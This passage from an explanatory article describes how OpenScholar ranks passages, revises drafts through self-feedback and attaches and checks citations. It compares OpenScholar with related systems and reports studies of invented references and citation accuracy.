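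SciRAG's scores generally peaked when it searched one or two levels deep into its smaller questions, then fell at three and four levels. Ding and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant papers found through citations. On average, a question took 2 minutes 39 seconds and cost 9 cents at two levels. At four levels, it took more than 7 minutes and cost 29 cents.

SciRAG's citations were less accurate than OpenScholar's on six of the seven sets of questions. On the computer science questions, its citation F1, which measures how well the citations support the claims in an answer, was 34.0, against 39.5 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. Ding and colleagues attribute this partly to SciRAG writing more sentences that summarise or draw inferences from several papers, which often have no citation of their own. This is more plausible than their other explanation, that OpenScholar used a version of GPT-4o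 specially trained in citation, because OpenScholar used the standard model.

None of these scores measures whether an answer cites the original paper. Citation F1 gives full credit to a later paper that supports the claim. Ding and colleagues also asked three people with at least a master's degree in computer science to rate answers to 30 questions. The raters gave SciRAG 4.00 out of 5 for coverage and OpenScholar 3.51, but none of their ratings specifically covered whether the papers were the right ones to cite. A more direct test would take a few hundred methods whose original papers are known and count how often each system finds those papers.

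## How passages are ranked and selected

OpenScholar's searches can return up to 250,000 words of text for a single question. Asai and colleagues say that giving all of it to the generator would be inefficient, and that irrelevant text can make even a strong model's answers worse. This step therefore keeps only the best five or ten passages.

### Processing the question and passage together

The retriever is poorly suited to this sorting because it embeds each passage before anyone asks a question, so it must use the same 768 numbers for every question. Suppose a user asks how chronic inflammation leads to colon cancer. One passage reports that inflamed tissue in mice later developed tumours, and another reports that tumours cause inflammation in the tissue around them. The two passages use almost the same words, so their embeddings are probably close together, but only the first answers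 the question.

The reranker receives the question and the passage as one piece of text. The numbers it uses to represent each word depend on all the other words, so "leads to" in the question can affect how it represents "tumours" in the passage. This may help it detect the direction of cause and effect. It outputs a single number, the relevance score. A model that processes the two texts together like this is called a cross-encoder, while one that embeds them separately, as the retriever does, is called a bi-encoder.

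The drawback is that the team can't do any of this work in advance. The result depends on the question, so the whole network has to run again on each passage for every new question. At 1,000 passages a second, which would be fast for a model of this size, processing 1,000 candidates takes one second, but processing all 234 million passages in the datastore would take about 65 hours.

OpenScholar's reranker started as a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which recommends using that model only after a faster search. BAAI's *bge reranker large* (2023) gives the example of finding 100 documents with embeddings and then reranking them to get the best three.

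### How the team trained the reranker

BAAI had trained its model on general pairs of texts in several languages. Asai and colleagues adapted it to scientific papers without asking any scientists to label passages:

1. They generated questions from randomly chosen abstracts in peS2o.
2. For each question, they retrieved the top ten passages.
3. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much larger language model from Meta, scored each passage's relevance from 1 to 5.
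4. Passages with a score of 4 or 5 became positive examples, and those with a 1 or 2 became negative examples. The team discarded passages with a 3.
5. They trained the reranker on these examples for five epochs, or complete passes through the data.

Discarding passages with the middle score removes the examples most likely to be mislabeled. The negative examples are also more useful than random passages because each one ranked in the top ten search results but received a low relevance score from Llama 3. A reranker has to correct search errors of this kind. BAAI also recommends using difficult negatives to train its model.

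The reranker in effect learns to approximate the relevance scores of Llama 3 70B, which is more than a hundred times larger and would be very slow at scoring a thousand passages for every question. It can also learn the larger model's errors. If Llama 3 tends to give high scores to passages that repeat the question's wording, the reranker will probably do the same. The preprint doesn't compare the labels with scientists' judgements. The labels also cover only relevance, so a passage from a badly designed study can be a positive example if it addresses the question.

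The released reranker seems to have 560 million parameters, as listed on the University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI's *OpenScholar Reranker* page, although the preprint gives 340 million. The files at OpenSciLM's *OpenScholar_Reranker* include 2.24 gigabytes of weights, which is 560 million numbers of four bytes each. They also show that the model has the design of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model whose large vocabulary accounts for almost half of its parameters. The team may have mistakenly given the size of BERT-large, a similar network with a smaller, English vocabulary and about 340 million parameters. With either figure, the reranker is three to five times the size of the retriever and far smaller than the generator.

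A limit on input length may matter more in practice. The command that Asai and colleagues provide for running the full pipeline includes a setting that adds the paper's abstract to the text the reranker scores. A version of the ranking code that another developer adapted and shared on Hugging Face puts the title and abstract before the passage. BAAI's example code cuts off the input at 512 tokens, or roughly 370 words. An average abstract and a full passage total about 440 words, not counting the question and title, so if OpenScholar uses the same order and limit, the cutoff often removes the last hundred words or so of a passage. The abstract may still be worth including, since it can supply context that the passage lacks.

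### Two rules for the final selection

OpenScholar selects ten passages based on their relevance scores, which it raises for passages from often-cited papers. It takes at most three passages from any one paper.

The candidates can include every passage of a paper, so without the first rule, a long review article on the right subject could fill all ten places. The limit of three passages per paper means the ten must come from at least four papers.

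But the rule doesn't prevent repetition between papers. The reranker scores each passage separately, so several passages that make the same point can all score highly. For the colon cancer question, the ten best could come from ten papers and all describe the same well-studied protein, although the user asked about mechanisms in general. A reranker that compared the candidates with one another could in principle avoid this. Some newer systems have a language model rank a list of candidates, but *LLM-Based Compact Reranking with Document Features for Scientific Retrieval* (2025) notes that such a model can typically handle only about 20 full texts at a time. It proposes replacing the full text with a compact description, including features such as the paper's category, so that more candidates fit.

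The preprint describes the second rule only as adding "normalized citation counts" to the relevance scores. The adapted code on Hugging Face shows one way to do this:

final score = relevance score + (paper's citations ÷ highest citation count among the candidates)

The bonus is therefore between 0 and 1. Its effect depends on the relevance scores, which BAAI says have no fixed range. A bonus of 1 can't make up for a ten-point gap, but it can easily determine which of several passages with close scores get the last places.

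### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are seven candidate passages for the colon cancer question and room for five. Four of the seven come from one long review.

| Passage | Relevance score | Paper's citations | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, passage 1 | 5.2 | 200 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Review, passage 2 | 4.9 | 200 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Review, passage 3 | 4.6 | 200 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
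| Review, passage 4 | 4.3 | 200 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| New study | 4.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Older study | 3.6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Classic study | 3.5 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

If passages were ranked by relevance alone, the generator would receive all four passages from the review and the one from the new study. The limit of three passages per paper removes the review's fourth passage and makes room for one from the older study. The bonus then raises the classic study from last place to fourth and drops the new study from the top five, even though the reranker scored the new study as more relevant than either the classic or the older study. The generator receives three passages from the review, one from the classic study and one from the older study.

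With this formula, an irrelevant paper can change which relevant papers the generator receives. If the search also returned a report on global cancer statistics with 20,000 citations and a relevance score of 0, the report would fall far short of the top five, even with the full bonus. But it would raise the highest citation count tenfold, which would shrink all the other bonuses to a tenth of their size. The classic study's final score would then fall to 3.6, and the new study would regain its place.

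### Who benefits from the citation bonus

The citation bonus favors original and well-known papers over new ones, as any ranking by citation count does. It may also put small fields at a disadvantage when a question involves a larger field, since papers in large fields tend to collect more citations. The bonus applies to the whole paper, so a famous article's side remarks receive it as well as its main finding.

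The Semantic Scholar search already picks the most-cited matches for each keyword, and the citation bonus then favours those papers again in the ranking. If researchers cite these papers after seeing them in OpenScholar, the papers will get a larger bonus next time.

Asai and colleagues didn't test the system without the bonus, so its effect is unknown. Comparing each paper only with others from the same year would be a simple way to make the bonus fairer to new work.

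The released code also has a stricter option that excludes every paper with fewer than a chosen number of citations. Asai and colleagues leave it off by default, which seems wise for a system meant to keep researchers up to date.

### Removing the reranker

To measure how much the reranker contributes, Asai and colleagues ran OpenScholar without it on the 100 computer science questions in ScholarQABench. They scored the answers for correctness, mainly by checking them against points that experts had listed, and for citation F1.

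| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 |

Both versions lost about two-fifths of their citation F1. Each of the other parts the team removed, including self-feedback and the final citation check, affected this score much less.

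Citation F1 fell by 19.7 points for OpenScholar-8B and 16.6 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, while correctness fell by 1.7 and 5.3 points. With only 100 questions and some randomness in how the generator writes, the 1.7-point drop could be chance, but the drops in citation F1 are too large for that.

The difference probably arises because a language model can fall back on its parametric knowledge when the passages are poor. It may still make many of the points the experts wanted, but it has nothing suitable to cite for them. A reader might not notice much wrong with such an answer without following the citations.

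The test may exaggerate how much the relevance scores themselves help. When reranking is off, the pipeline takes the first ten passages in the saved search results, according to Asai and colleagues' notes to their code. Those results seem to list the datastore's passages first, followed by those from Semantic Scholar and the web. If so, removing the reranker also removed everything the live searches had found, including all papers published after January 2023.

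It is also unclear whether the limit of three passages and the citation bonus stayed in place. Because the team removed reranking instead of substituting BAAI's original model, the test doesn't show how much training on scientific papers helped.

### How many passages to keep

A generator can be given too many passages, even when they are well ranked. Asai and colleagues varied the number of passages from 5 to 25 on the same computer science questions. They compared their 8-billion-parameter generator with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B they had trained it from.

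Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five. Beyond ten, its correctness declined and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. The model's context limit doesn't explain the decline, since twenty-five passages are roughly 8,500 tokens and Llama 3.1 can accept 128,000.

The trained generator performed well with up to about 20 passages. Its citation F1 declined somewhat but stayed around 40, similar to that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size. It probably performed better because its training included long inputs of scientific passages.

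This tolerance is useful because the extra searches during revision can give the generator more than ten passages. If its answers got worse beyond ten, the added passages might help little.

However, if the passages were in order of rank, the eleventh to twenty-fifth were less relevant on average than the first ten. The test therefore can't show whether Llama 3.1 8B struggled with the amount of text, the weaker passages in it, or both.

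Ranking still helps newer systems that can take in far more text. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) tested AI agents that search repeatedly before answering, with a reranker that sorted the top 10, 20 or 50 results. The reranker consistently improved the results the agents received and reduced the overall cost of the tokens they used. The best balance of cost and quality often came from a reranker that reasoned briefly before ordering the results, whereas OpenScholar's reranker produces only a score, without reasoning.

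## How the answer is drafted and revised

For a question that needs several papers, the generator starts with the ten passages left after ranking. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation produces a single answer from the passages it retrieves. Asai and colleagues point out that an answer written in one step can make claims the passages don't support or leave out information that the first search missed. OpenScholar's self-feedback loop is meant to fix both problems.

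### The loop as an algorithm

As before, x is the question, P is the set of passages and G is the generator.

1. Draft: the generator writes a first answer, y₀ = G(x, P), with markers that tie its statements to passages.
2. Feedback: the generator writes a list of comments on y₀, from f₁ to f_T, where T is at most three. Each comment is a single sentence. If comment f_k points out missing content, the generator also writes a search query, q_k.
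3. Revision: the pipeline takes the comments in order, from k = 1 to T. If f_k has a query, the pipeline searches with it and adds the new passages to P. The generator then rewrites the answer: y_k = G(x, yₖ₋₁, f_k, P).
4. The last version, y_T, goes on to the final citation check.

If the feedback contains three comments, the generator runs five times before the citation check: once for the draft, once for the feedback and three times for the revisions. Each revision produces a complete new answer of up to 3,000 tokens. The generator samples words with some randomness, so the same question can lead to different comments on another run.

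The preprint describes the extra searches as using the full search pipeline. But in the released code, the setting that adds these searches to the loop uses only Semantic Scholar, according to Asai and colleagues' notes. If the experiments worked the same way, the extra searches returned abstracts but no full texts. A search prompted by a comment asking for more detail about a study's method might then have found little of use.

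### An illustrative trace

The table shows how the loop might handle the question about inflammation and colon cancer. The text and the numbers are invented.

| Step | What the generator writes | Passages in P |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ | Three paragraphs on IL-6, a signalling protein that helps damaged cells survive | 10 |
| f₁ | "Add mechanisms other than IL-6, such as DNA damage." Query: "oxidative DNA damage colitis colon cancer" | 10 |
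| f₂ | "State which findings come from mice and which from patients." | 10 |
| f₃ | "Merge the second and third paragraphs, which overlap." | 10 |
| y₁ | A new paragraph on how inflamed tissue produces molecules that damage DNA | 13 |
| y₂ | The same answer, with each finding labelled as mouse or human | 13 |
| y₃ | The same answer, with the two overlapping paragraphs merged | 13 |

The generator wrote all three comments before the paragraph on DNA damage existed, so none of them covers any contradiction between that paragraph and an earlier one. The third comment may also be out of date by the time the generator acts on it, since the first revision could have put the new paragraph second.

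Asai and colleagues considered writing new feedback after every revision but decided against it because users would wait longer. They say a fixed list of comments remains effective because the comments usually concern different aspects of the answer, but they give no figures for this. The time saved is probably modest, since with one new comment per round, three revisions would take seven runs of the generator instead of five, and the two extra runs would produce only a sentence or so each.

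The loop is fairly slow and expensive. In the team's tests, OpenScholar-GPT-4o took an average of 1.5 minutes per answer, compared with half a minute for GPT-4o without retrieval. Answering a computer science question with GPT-4o in one step from retrieved passages cost about 1 cent, and the full pipeline cost 5 cents. Most of that increase probably comes from the extra writing, because the reranker is much smaller than the generator.

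### Self-Refine and Self-RAG

The idea of having a model revise its own work was about a year and a half old when OpenScholar came out. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single language model write something, comment on it and rewrite it, with no further training. They gave the model examples of useful comments, which named a specific fault and proposed a fix. The model commented afresh on each version for up to four rounds, with all earlier versions and comments in its input so that it could avoid repeating mistakes. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the methods that improve answers by using more computation when the model is run, rather than during training.

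Self-Refine did no searching, so the model had to improve its text using only what it already had. The other predecessor, *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), shares some authors with OpenScholar and combined self-criticism with retrieval. It trained a model to write short labels, called reflection tokens, along with its text. The labels record whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the answer is on a scale of 1 to 5.

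Self-RAG works one sentence at a time. When the model decides to search, it writes a candidate sentence from each retrieved passage, and the system scores the candidates:

score = p + w₁ · relevance + w₂ · support + w₃ · usefulness

Here p is the probability the model gives to the sentence. The relevance and support terms are the probabilities it gives to the best label of each kind, such as "fully supported", and the usefulness term is calculated similarly. The weights w₁ to w₃ are adjustable, so someone who cares most about accurate citations can raise w₂. The system keeps the highest-scoring sentences unchanged and drops the rest.

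OpenScholar's loop is close to Self-Refine's, with Self-RAG's ability to search partway through the work:

| | Self-Refine | Self-RAG | OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of criticism | Free text | Fixed labels | Free text |
| When the model writes it | After every version | With every sentence | Once, after the first draft |
| What follows | A rewrite | A choice between candidates | Up to three rewrites |
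| New searches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special training | No | Yes | Optional |

Asai and colleagues say they replaced Self-RAG's fixed labels with free text so that the generator could comment on anything, including organisation and completeness. Self-RAG's labels can mark a sentence as unsupported, but they can't indicate that an answer about colon cancer has left out DNA damage. Free text also works with models that the team can't modify, such as GPT-4o, because OpenScholar only has to prompt them for comments. Self-RAG had to add its labels to the model's vocabulary and train the model to use them.

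A drawback of this change is that free text doesn't give OpenScholar a score for comparing versions. Self-RAG can identify its highest-scoring candidate, but OpenScholar always continues with the latest version, even if the previous one was better.

Another approach, corrective RAG, checks the passages before the model writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a separate evaluator that grades each retrieved document, with the system falling back on a web search if none is clearly relevant. This catches a failed search early, but it wouldn't help if all ten passages were relevant and covered the same mechanism. That gap is easier to notice in a draft.

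### Removing the feedback

Asai and colleagues measured how much the loop contributes by running the pipeline without it on the 100 computer science questions they had used to test the reranker.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B without feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 |

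Without feedback, OpenScholar-GPT-4o lost 2.6 points of correctness and 8.5 points of citation F1. OpenScholar-8B lost almost no correctness, and its citations got slightly better.

The 2.6-point difference is weak evidence by itself because a language model grades the answers for correctness, and its grades vary. When Singh and colleagues regraded OpenScholar-GPT-4o, they got 53.5 instead of 57.7, a difference of 4.2 points that they attribute to variation between runs. The drop in citation F1 is stronger evidence because it is about a fifth of the system's score. A plausible cause is that the loop retrieves passages for claims that had no suitable source.

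Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit greatly from self-feedback, which they note agrees with Self-Refine. They also observed that GPT-4o acted on comments more effectively than the 8-billion-parameter generator. But they had trained the smaller generator on answers produced by the feedback loop, partly so that it would write better answers without the loop. If the training worked, OpenScholar-8B's first drafts already contain much of what the revisions would have added, so it has less to gain from feedback. Running Llama 3.1 8B without this training, both with and without feedback, would help show whether the smaller gain comes from the model's lower ability or from its training. The team's test with an untrained model kept the feedback on.

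The slight rise in citation F1 for OpenScholar-8B may be due to chance. If it's real, one possible reason is that a small model drops some citation markers each time it rewrites the whole answer. Either way, feedback is optional in the released code, and someone running OpenScholar-8B on similar questions could probably turn it off and avoid up to four generator runs per question, with very little loss in quality.

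The team also had Llama 3.1 70B write answers for training data using the full loop, then compare each first draft with the final version. The model rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time. Asai and colleagues attribute this to over-editing and to repetition that built up over several revisions.

The true share of revisions that made the answer worse could well be higher, because Llama 3.1 70B had written the comments itself and may have been inclined to approve of an answer that followed them. Language model judges also tend to favour longer answers, which would favour revisions that add material. For the training data, the team kept whichever version the model preferred. The pipeline that answers users' questions doesn't include this comparison, so if the same rate applied there, about one user in five would get an answer worse than one the system had already written. Adding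 the comparison would take one more run of the generator, which seems worthwhile.

### When a model can improve its own work

The results in *Self-Refine* suggest that a model's ability to correct its own draft without new information depends on whether the faults are easy to see once the text exists. Madaan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a sentence that used as many as 30 given concepts. Its score rose from 15 to 45 with self-feedback, probably because a missing concept is easier to notice after the sentence is written than during writing. On mathematics problems, where faulty reasoning can look sound, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT, another model in the study, said that everything looked good for 94% of the problems.

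Most failures came from bad feedback. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases, in mathematics and in speeding up code, where the method hadn't improved the output. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback but applied it badly in only 6%.

A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, couldn't reliably write feedback in the required form. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its first answer or invented a conversation. Criticising a draft and acting on criticism seem to be separate skills, and a small model may lack both, which is a good reason to train a small generator on both tasks, as the OpenScholar team did.

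This suggests that OpenScholar's loop is better at filling gaps than at correcting errors. The omission is visible when a draft covers only one mechanism and the user asked for several. But if the generator misreads a passage and reports a finding in mice as a finding in patients, the sentence looks normal, and the model may misread the passage again.

OpenScholar has an advantage over Self-Refine because its searches bring in information that the generator didn't have when it wrote the draft. Madaan and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where the gain rose to more than 5 points when the model had outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong. Most of the benefit in OpenScholar may come from the new passages rather than the criticism. A test that kept the comments but blocked the new searches would settle this, but Asai and colleagues removed both together.

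Another option is to have a different model critique the draft. In *Dedicated Feedback and Edit Models*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one model to give feedback and another to make the edits, much as people ask others to comment on their work. A separate critic may not miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft, but running the system then requires hosting more than one large model.

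### Scholar QA

Ai2's next system, ScholarQA, does much more preparation before it writes and has no revision loop. Singh and colleagues describe a search that returns up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, from which a reranker keeps the best 50 texts, five times as many as OpenScholar starts with. A language model, at the time Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then composes the report in three stages:

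1. Extract quotes. The model receives one paper at a time, as an abstract plus the selected passages, and copies out the parts that help to answer the question. If nothing in the paper is relevant, the system drops it.
2. Make an outline. The model lists the themes that the answer should cover, in order, and chooses paragraphs or a bulleted list for each section. The first section always gives background. The system then assigns the quotes to sections.
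3. Write the sections. The model writes them one after another, using the quotes for that section and the text of the sections before it. For lists, the system can add a table comparing the papers.

The quotes keep irrelevant text out of the writing stage and give the reader something short to check. They also help with a weakness of OpenScholar, which tends to cite papers that mention a method instead of the one that introduced it. When a quote cites another paper, ScholarQA can use that paper's abstract and cite the paper directly, even if the search didn't find it.

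The model lists its themes without using the quotes, so a section can end up with no evidence. The model then writes that section from what it learned in training and labels the source "LLM Memory". An earlier version could write only from the quotes. When the search went badly, it discussed whatever the quotes contained and didn't answer the question.

Singh and colleagues compared the system with others on the same 100 computer science questions. The table gives the score for the points experts wanted in an answer, the total score (which also includes length, level of expertise and citations), and citation F1.

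| System | Experts' points | Total | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| ScholarQA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| STORM, which writes Wikipedia-style articles | 54.2 | 59.5 | 40.2 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without retrieval | 61.5 | 55.9 | not tested |

ScholarQA did better than OpenScholar on every measure, but this doesn't show that an outline works better than a revision loop. The two systems used different language models and different collections of passages, and no test removed only the outline. The choice of model matters, since replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 raised the score for the experts' points by 5.4, more than half of the gap between ScholarQA and OpenScholar.

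The most surprising result is in the last row, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered more of the experts' points from memory than it did as part of ScholarQA. The pipeline's higher total therefore comes from the other criteria, which give credit for citations and supporting evidence. These still help researchers who need to check the claims.

Part of ScholarQA's score may also reflect changes made with this test in mind. Singh and colleagues found that the scoring criteria for more than 30% of the questions called for background information, even where the question itself might not. They then made the first section of each answer a background section, before measuring the scores they published.

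Ai2 also received feedback from the public. In nine weeks, 8,219 visitors asked 30,200 questions and left 2,433 ratings, 85% of them positive. Visitors could rate single sections and tables as well as whole reports, so one answer could receive several ratings, and the ratings cover at most 8% of the questions. The visitors who left ratings may also not be typical.

The team read 383 neutral or negative comments to see what had gone wrong. The category counts add up to 755, so a comment could apparently belong to more than one.

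| Complaint | Count |
|---|---|
| Not enough detail, or not specific enough | 289 |
| General comments on quality | 149 |
| Wrong or missing references | 126 |
| Off-topic, or misunderstood the question | 113 |
| Language or format | 78 |

Users wanted more detail even though the average ScholarQA report was already about 2,400 words long, more than three times the length of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers in its expert evaluation. Some users said that a report covered the general subject but not their question. One had asked about mobilisation techniques and received an answer about exercise therapy. If the outline is based on a misunderstanding, every section after it is affected. Feedback on a finished draft might correct the error, but ScholarQA has no later stage that does this.

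A report took 2.5 minutes on average and cost 50 cents, about ten times as much as an answer from OpenScholar-GPT-4o. But users could start reading the first section after about 50 seconds, because the system never changes a section after writing it. OpenScholar can't safely show its answer early, since each revision may change any part of it.

### OpenScholar inside Medea

Other researchers have used OpenScholar's writing step without its search. *Medea* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that uses data on gene activity to help biologists look for drug targets. The agent finds papers through Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another open index of research, and screens them for relevance. OpenScholar then summarizes the papers that remain. A panel of language models weighs this evidence against the agent's own analysis of the data, and can decline to answer if the evidence is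 too weak.

In one test, Medea had to choose which of five genes was the most promising target for a given disease and cell type. When it could use only the literature, it declined to answer in 77.6% of cases on average. Sui and colleagues say this is because little has been published on targets in specific cell types. The test covered the search, the screening and the summary together, so it doesn't show how good OpenScholar's summaries were.

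A literature summary can be misleading about a particular patient. In one example, a woman with bladder cancer had a tumour with many mutations, and the literature step emphasised studies linking this to a good response to immunotherapy. The analysis of gene activity in her tumour predicted that the treatment would fail. Medea's answer followed the gene activity analysis, partly because the number of mutations is an unreliable guide on its own, and her cancer did progress.

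## How citations are attached and checked

OpenScholar numbers the passages before giving them to its generator, which puts these numbers in its draft to show which passage each statement comes from. Every number leads back to a stored passage, so software can fill in the authors, title and link, and the generator doesn't have to write out any references.

After the last revision, the generator checks the answer again for what Asai and colleagues call citation-worthy statements, which are scientific claims that need justification. If one lacks a proper citation, the generator inserts the number of a passage that supports it. For example, the answer about colon cancer might state, without a citation, that IL-6 activates a protein called STAT3 in the cells lining the colon. If passage 7 reports this, the generator adds a 7 to the sentence.

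If no passage supports a sentence, the pipeline leaves it in the answer without a citation, and the reader has to notice that the citation number is missing. Keeping such sentences makes some sense, since a true and useful statement may have no source among the ten passages.

Adding citations after a claim is written is risky because the generator may attach a passage that covers the same subject but doesn't support the claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested an extreme version of this. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On average, the passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements. When ChatGPT wrote from five retrieved passages and cited them as it went, the figure was 73.6%, although the answers were only slightly more accurate.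 The problem should be much smaller in OpenScholar, which writes its answer from retrieved passages and adds late citations only to fill gaps.

A citation can fail because the cited paper doesn't exist, the cited passage doesn't support the sentence, or another paper deserves the credit. Asai and colleagues measured only the first two problems.

### Invented references

Asai and colleagues counted invented references by asking language models without search to answer questions and list the titles of the papers they cited. They then checked whether those papers exist.

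| Model | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Invented | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

Most of the real papers that the models without search cited were no help either, because their abstracts didn't support the claims.

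The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4o's rate as 78 to 90%, as does the journal's press release on Nature Asia, but the table shows almost 95% for biomedicine. The text next to the table gives 78 to 98%, which fits all three models without search. The table is the best guide because it includes the counts behind the percentages. Its figures are shares of references, whereas the abstract's "78-90% of the time" could mean shares of answers.

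OpenScholar-8B's zero is largely a result of its design, because a model that cites by passage number can't invent a paper as long as it uses only the numbers it received. But it can still cite from memory. Asai gives the example of a demo answer that cites "Si et al." without a link because the search hadn't retrieved that paper. If the team counted only numbered citations, the table would leave out citations like this one.

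The rates for GPT-4o are much higher than some other researchers have found. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study of mental health reviews, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that Walters and Wilder checked references by hand and found that the older GPT-4 had invented 18% of its references and GPT-3.5 had invented 55%. The OpenScholar team's questions were often narrow and needed several papers, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

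The checking method can also greatly change the measured rate of invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in recent survey papers about language models were phantoms. A second check, using the papers' source files, found a rate of about 0.14%. Errors in extracting and classifying the references had inflated the original figure. If the OpenScholar team required an exact title match, a real paper cited with one wrong word in its title would have counted as invented.

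Invented references reach the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone don't exist. The invented references disproportionately credited researchers who were already prominent, so they may distort who gets recognition.

### Newer models and web search

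The team compared OpenScholar with models from 2024 that had no search, so the comparison is weak evidence about the products researchers use now. Turner (2026) says in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* that no one uses GPT-4o any more and that, in Turner's experience, newer models invent far fewer references.

Without search, however, newer models don't always invent fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer models. The share of invented references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek's models and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi's. It stayed about the same for one pair of Qwen models and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for the other. But the newer models cited so much more that the number of invented references per response rose in all four pairs. The paper suggests this is because developers now train models with search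 tools and reward them for citing what they find. When the tools aren't available, the models may keep citing and make up the references.

When models can search the web, they seem to rarely invent papers, but many of their references are still wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 cardiology reviews, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faulty references, or between 6 and 14 in total, were to invented papers. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, so someone who checked only that the link worked would miss the error.

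Models with search also get the details of real papers wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and authors and asking for a full bibliographic entry. Of the entries, 50.9% were entirely correct. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones, which suggests that the models relied heavily on memory even though they could search. When a program fetched the official record and the model revised its entry to match, 78.3% of entries were entirely correct.

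OpenScholar's numbered passages should prevent most errors of this kind, because the generator doesn't need to write identifiers, dates or author lists. This still matters in 2026, even though the comparison with GPT-4o is out of date.

A similar restriction may explain a difference between two commercial research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Rao and colleagues found that 13.3% of the web addresses cited by Google's agent had probably never existed, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. They suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't see inside either system.

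They also gave three models a tool that tests whether each web address works, and the share of broken addresses in the final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses already flagged as false, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still broken. A check only helps if the model acts on the result, so any system that leaves the last check to a small generator calls for caution.

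### Citation precision, recall and F1

A real paper can still be poor evidence for the sentence that cites it. To measure support, Asai and colleagues follow the definitions that Gao and colleagues introduced:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their cited passages taken together. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a sentence. A citation fails if its sentence lacks full support. It also fails if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations are sufficient without it.
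- Citation F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. An answer with ten sentences and a single perfect citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Its F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

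Suppose an answer about colon cancer has three sentences and four citations:

| Sentence | Passages cited | What the passages report | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed tissue in the colon releases IL-6. | 1 | The same finding | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| IL-6 helps damaged cells survive, and these cells can form tumours. | 2 and 3 | Survival in passage 2, tumours in passage 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
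| Anti-inflammatory drugs prevent most colon cancers in patients. | 4 | Fewer tumours in treated mice | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 0.67. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 0.75. The F1 is:

2 × 0.75 × 0.67 ÷ (0.75 + 0.67) = 0.71

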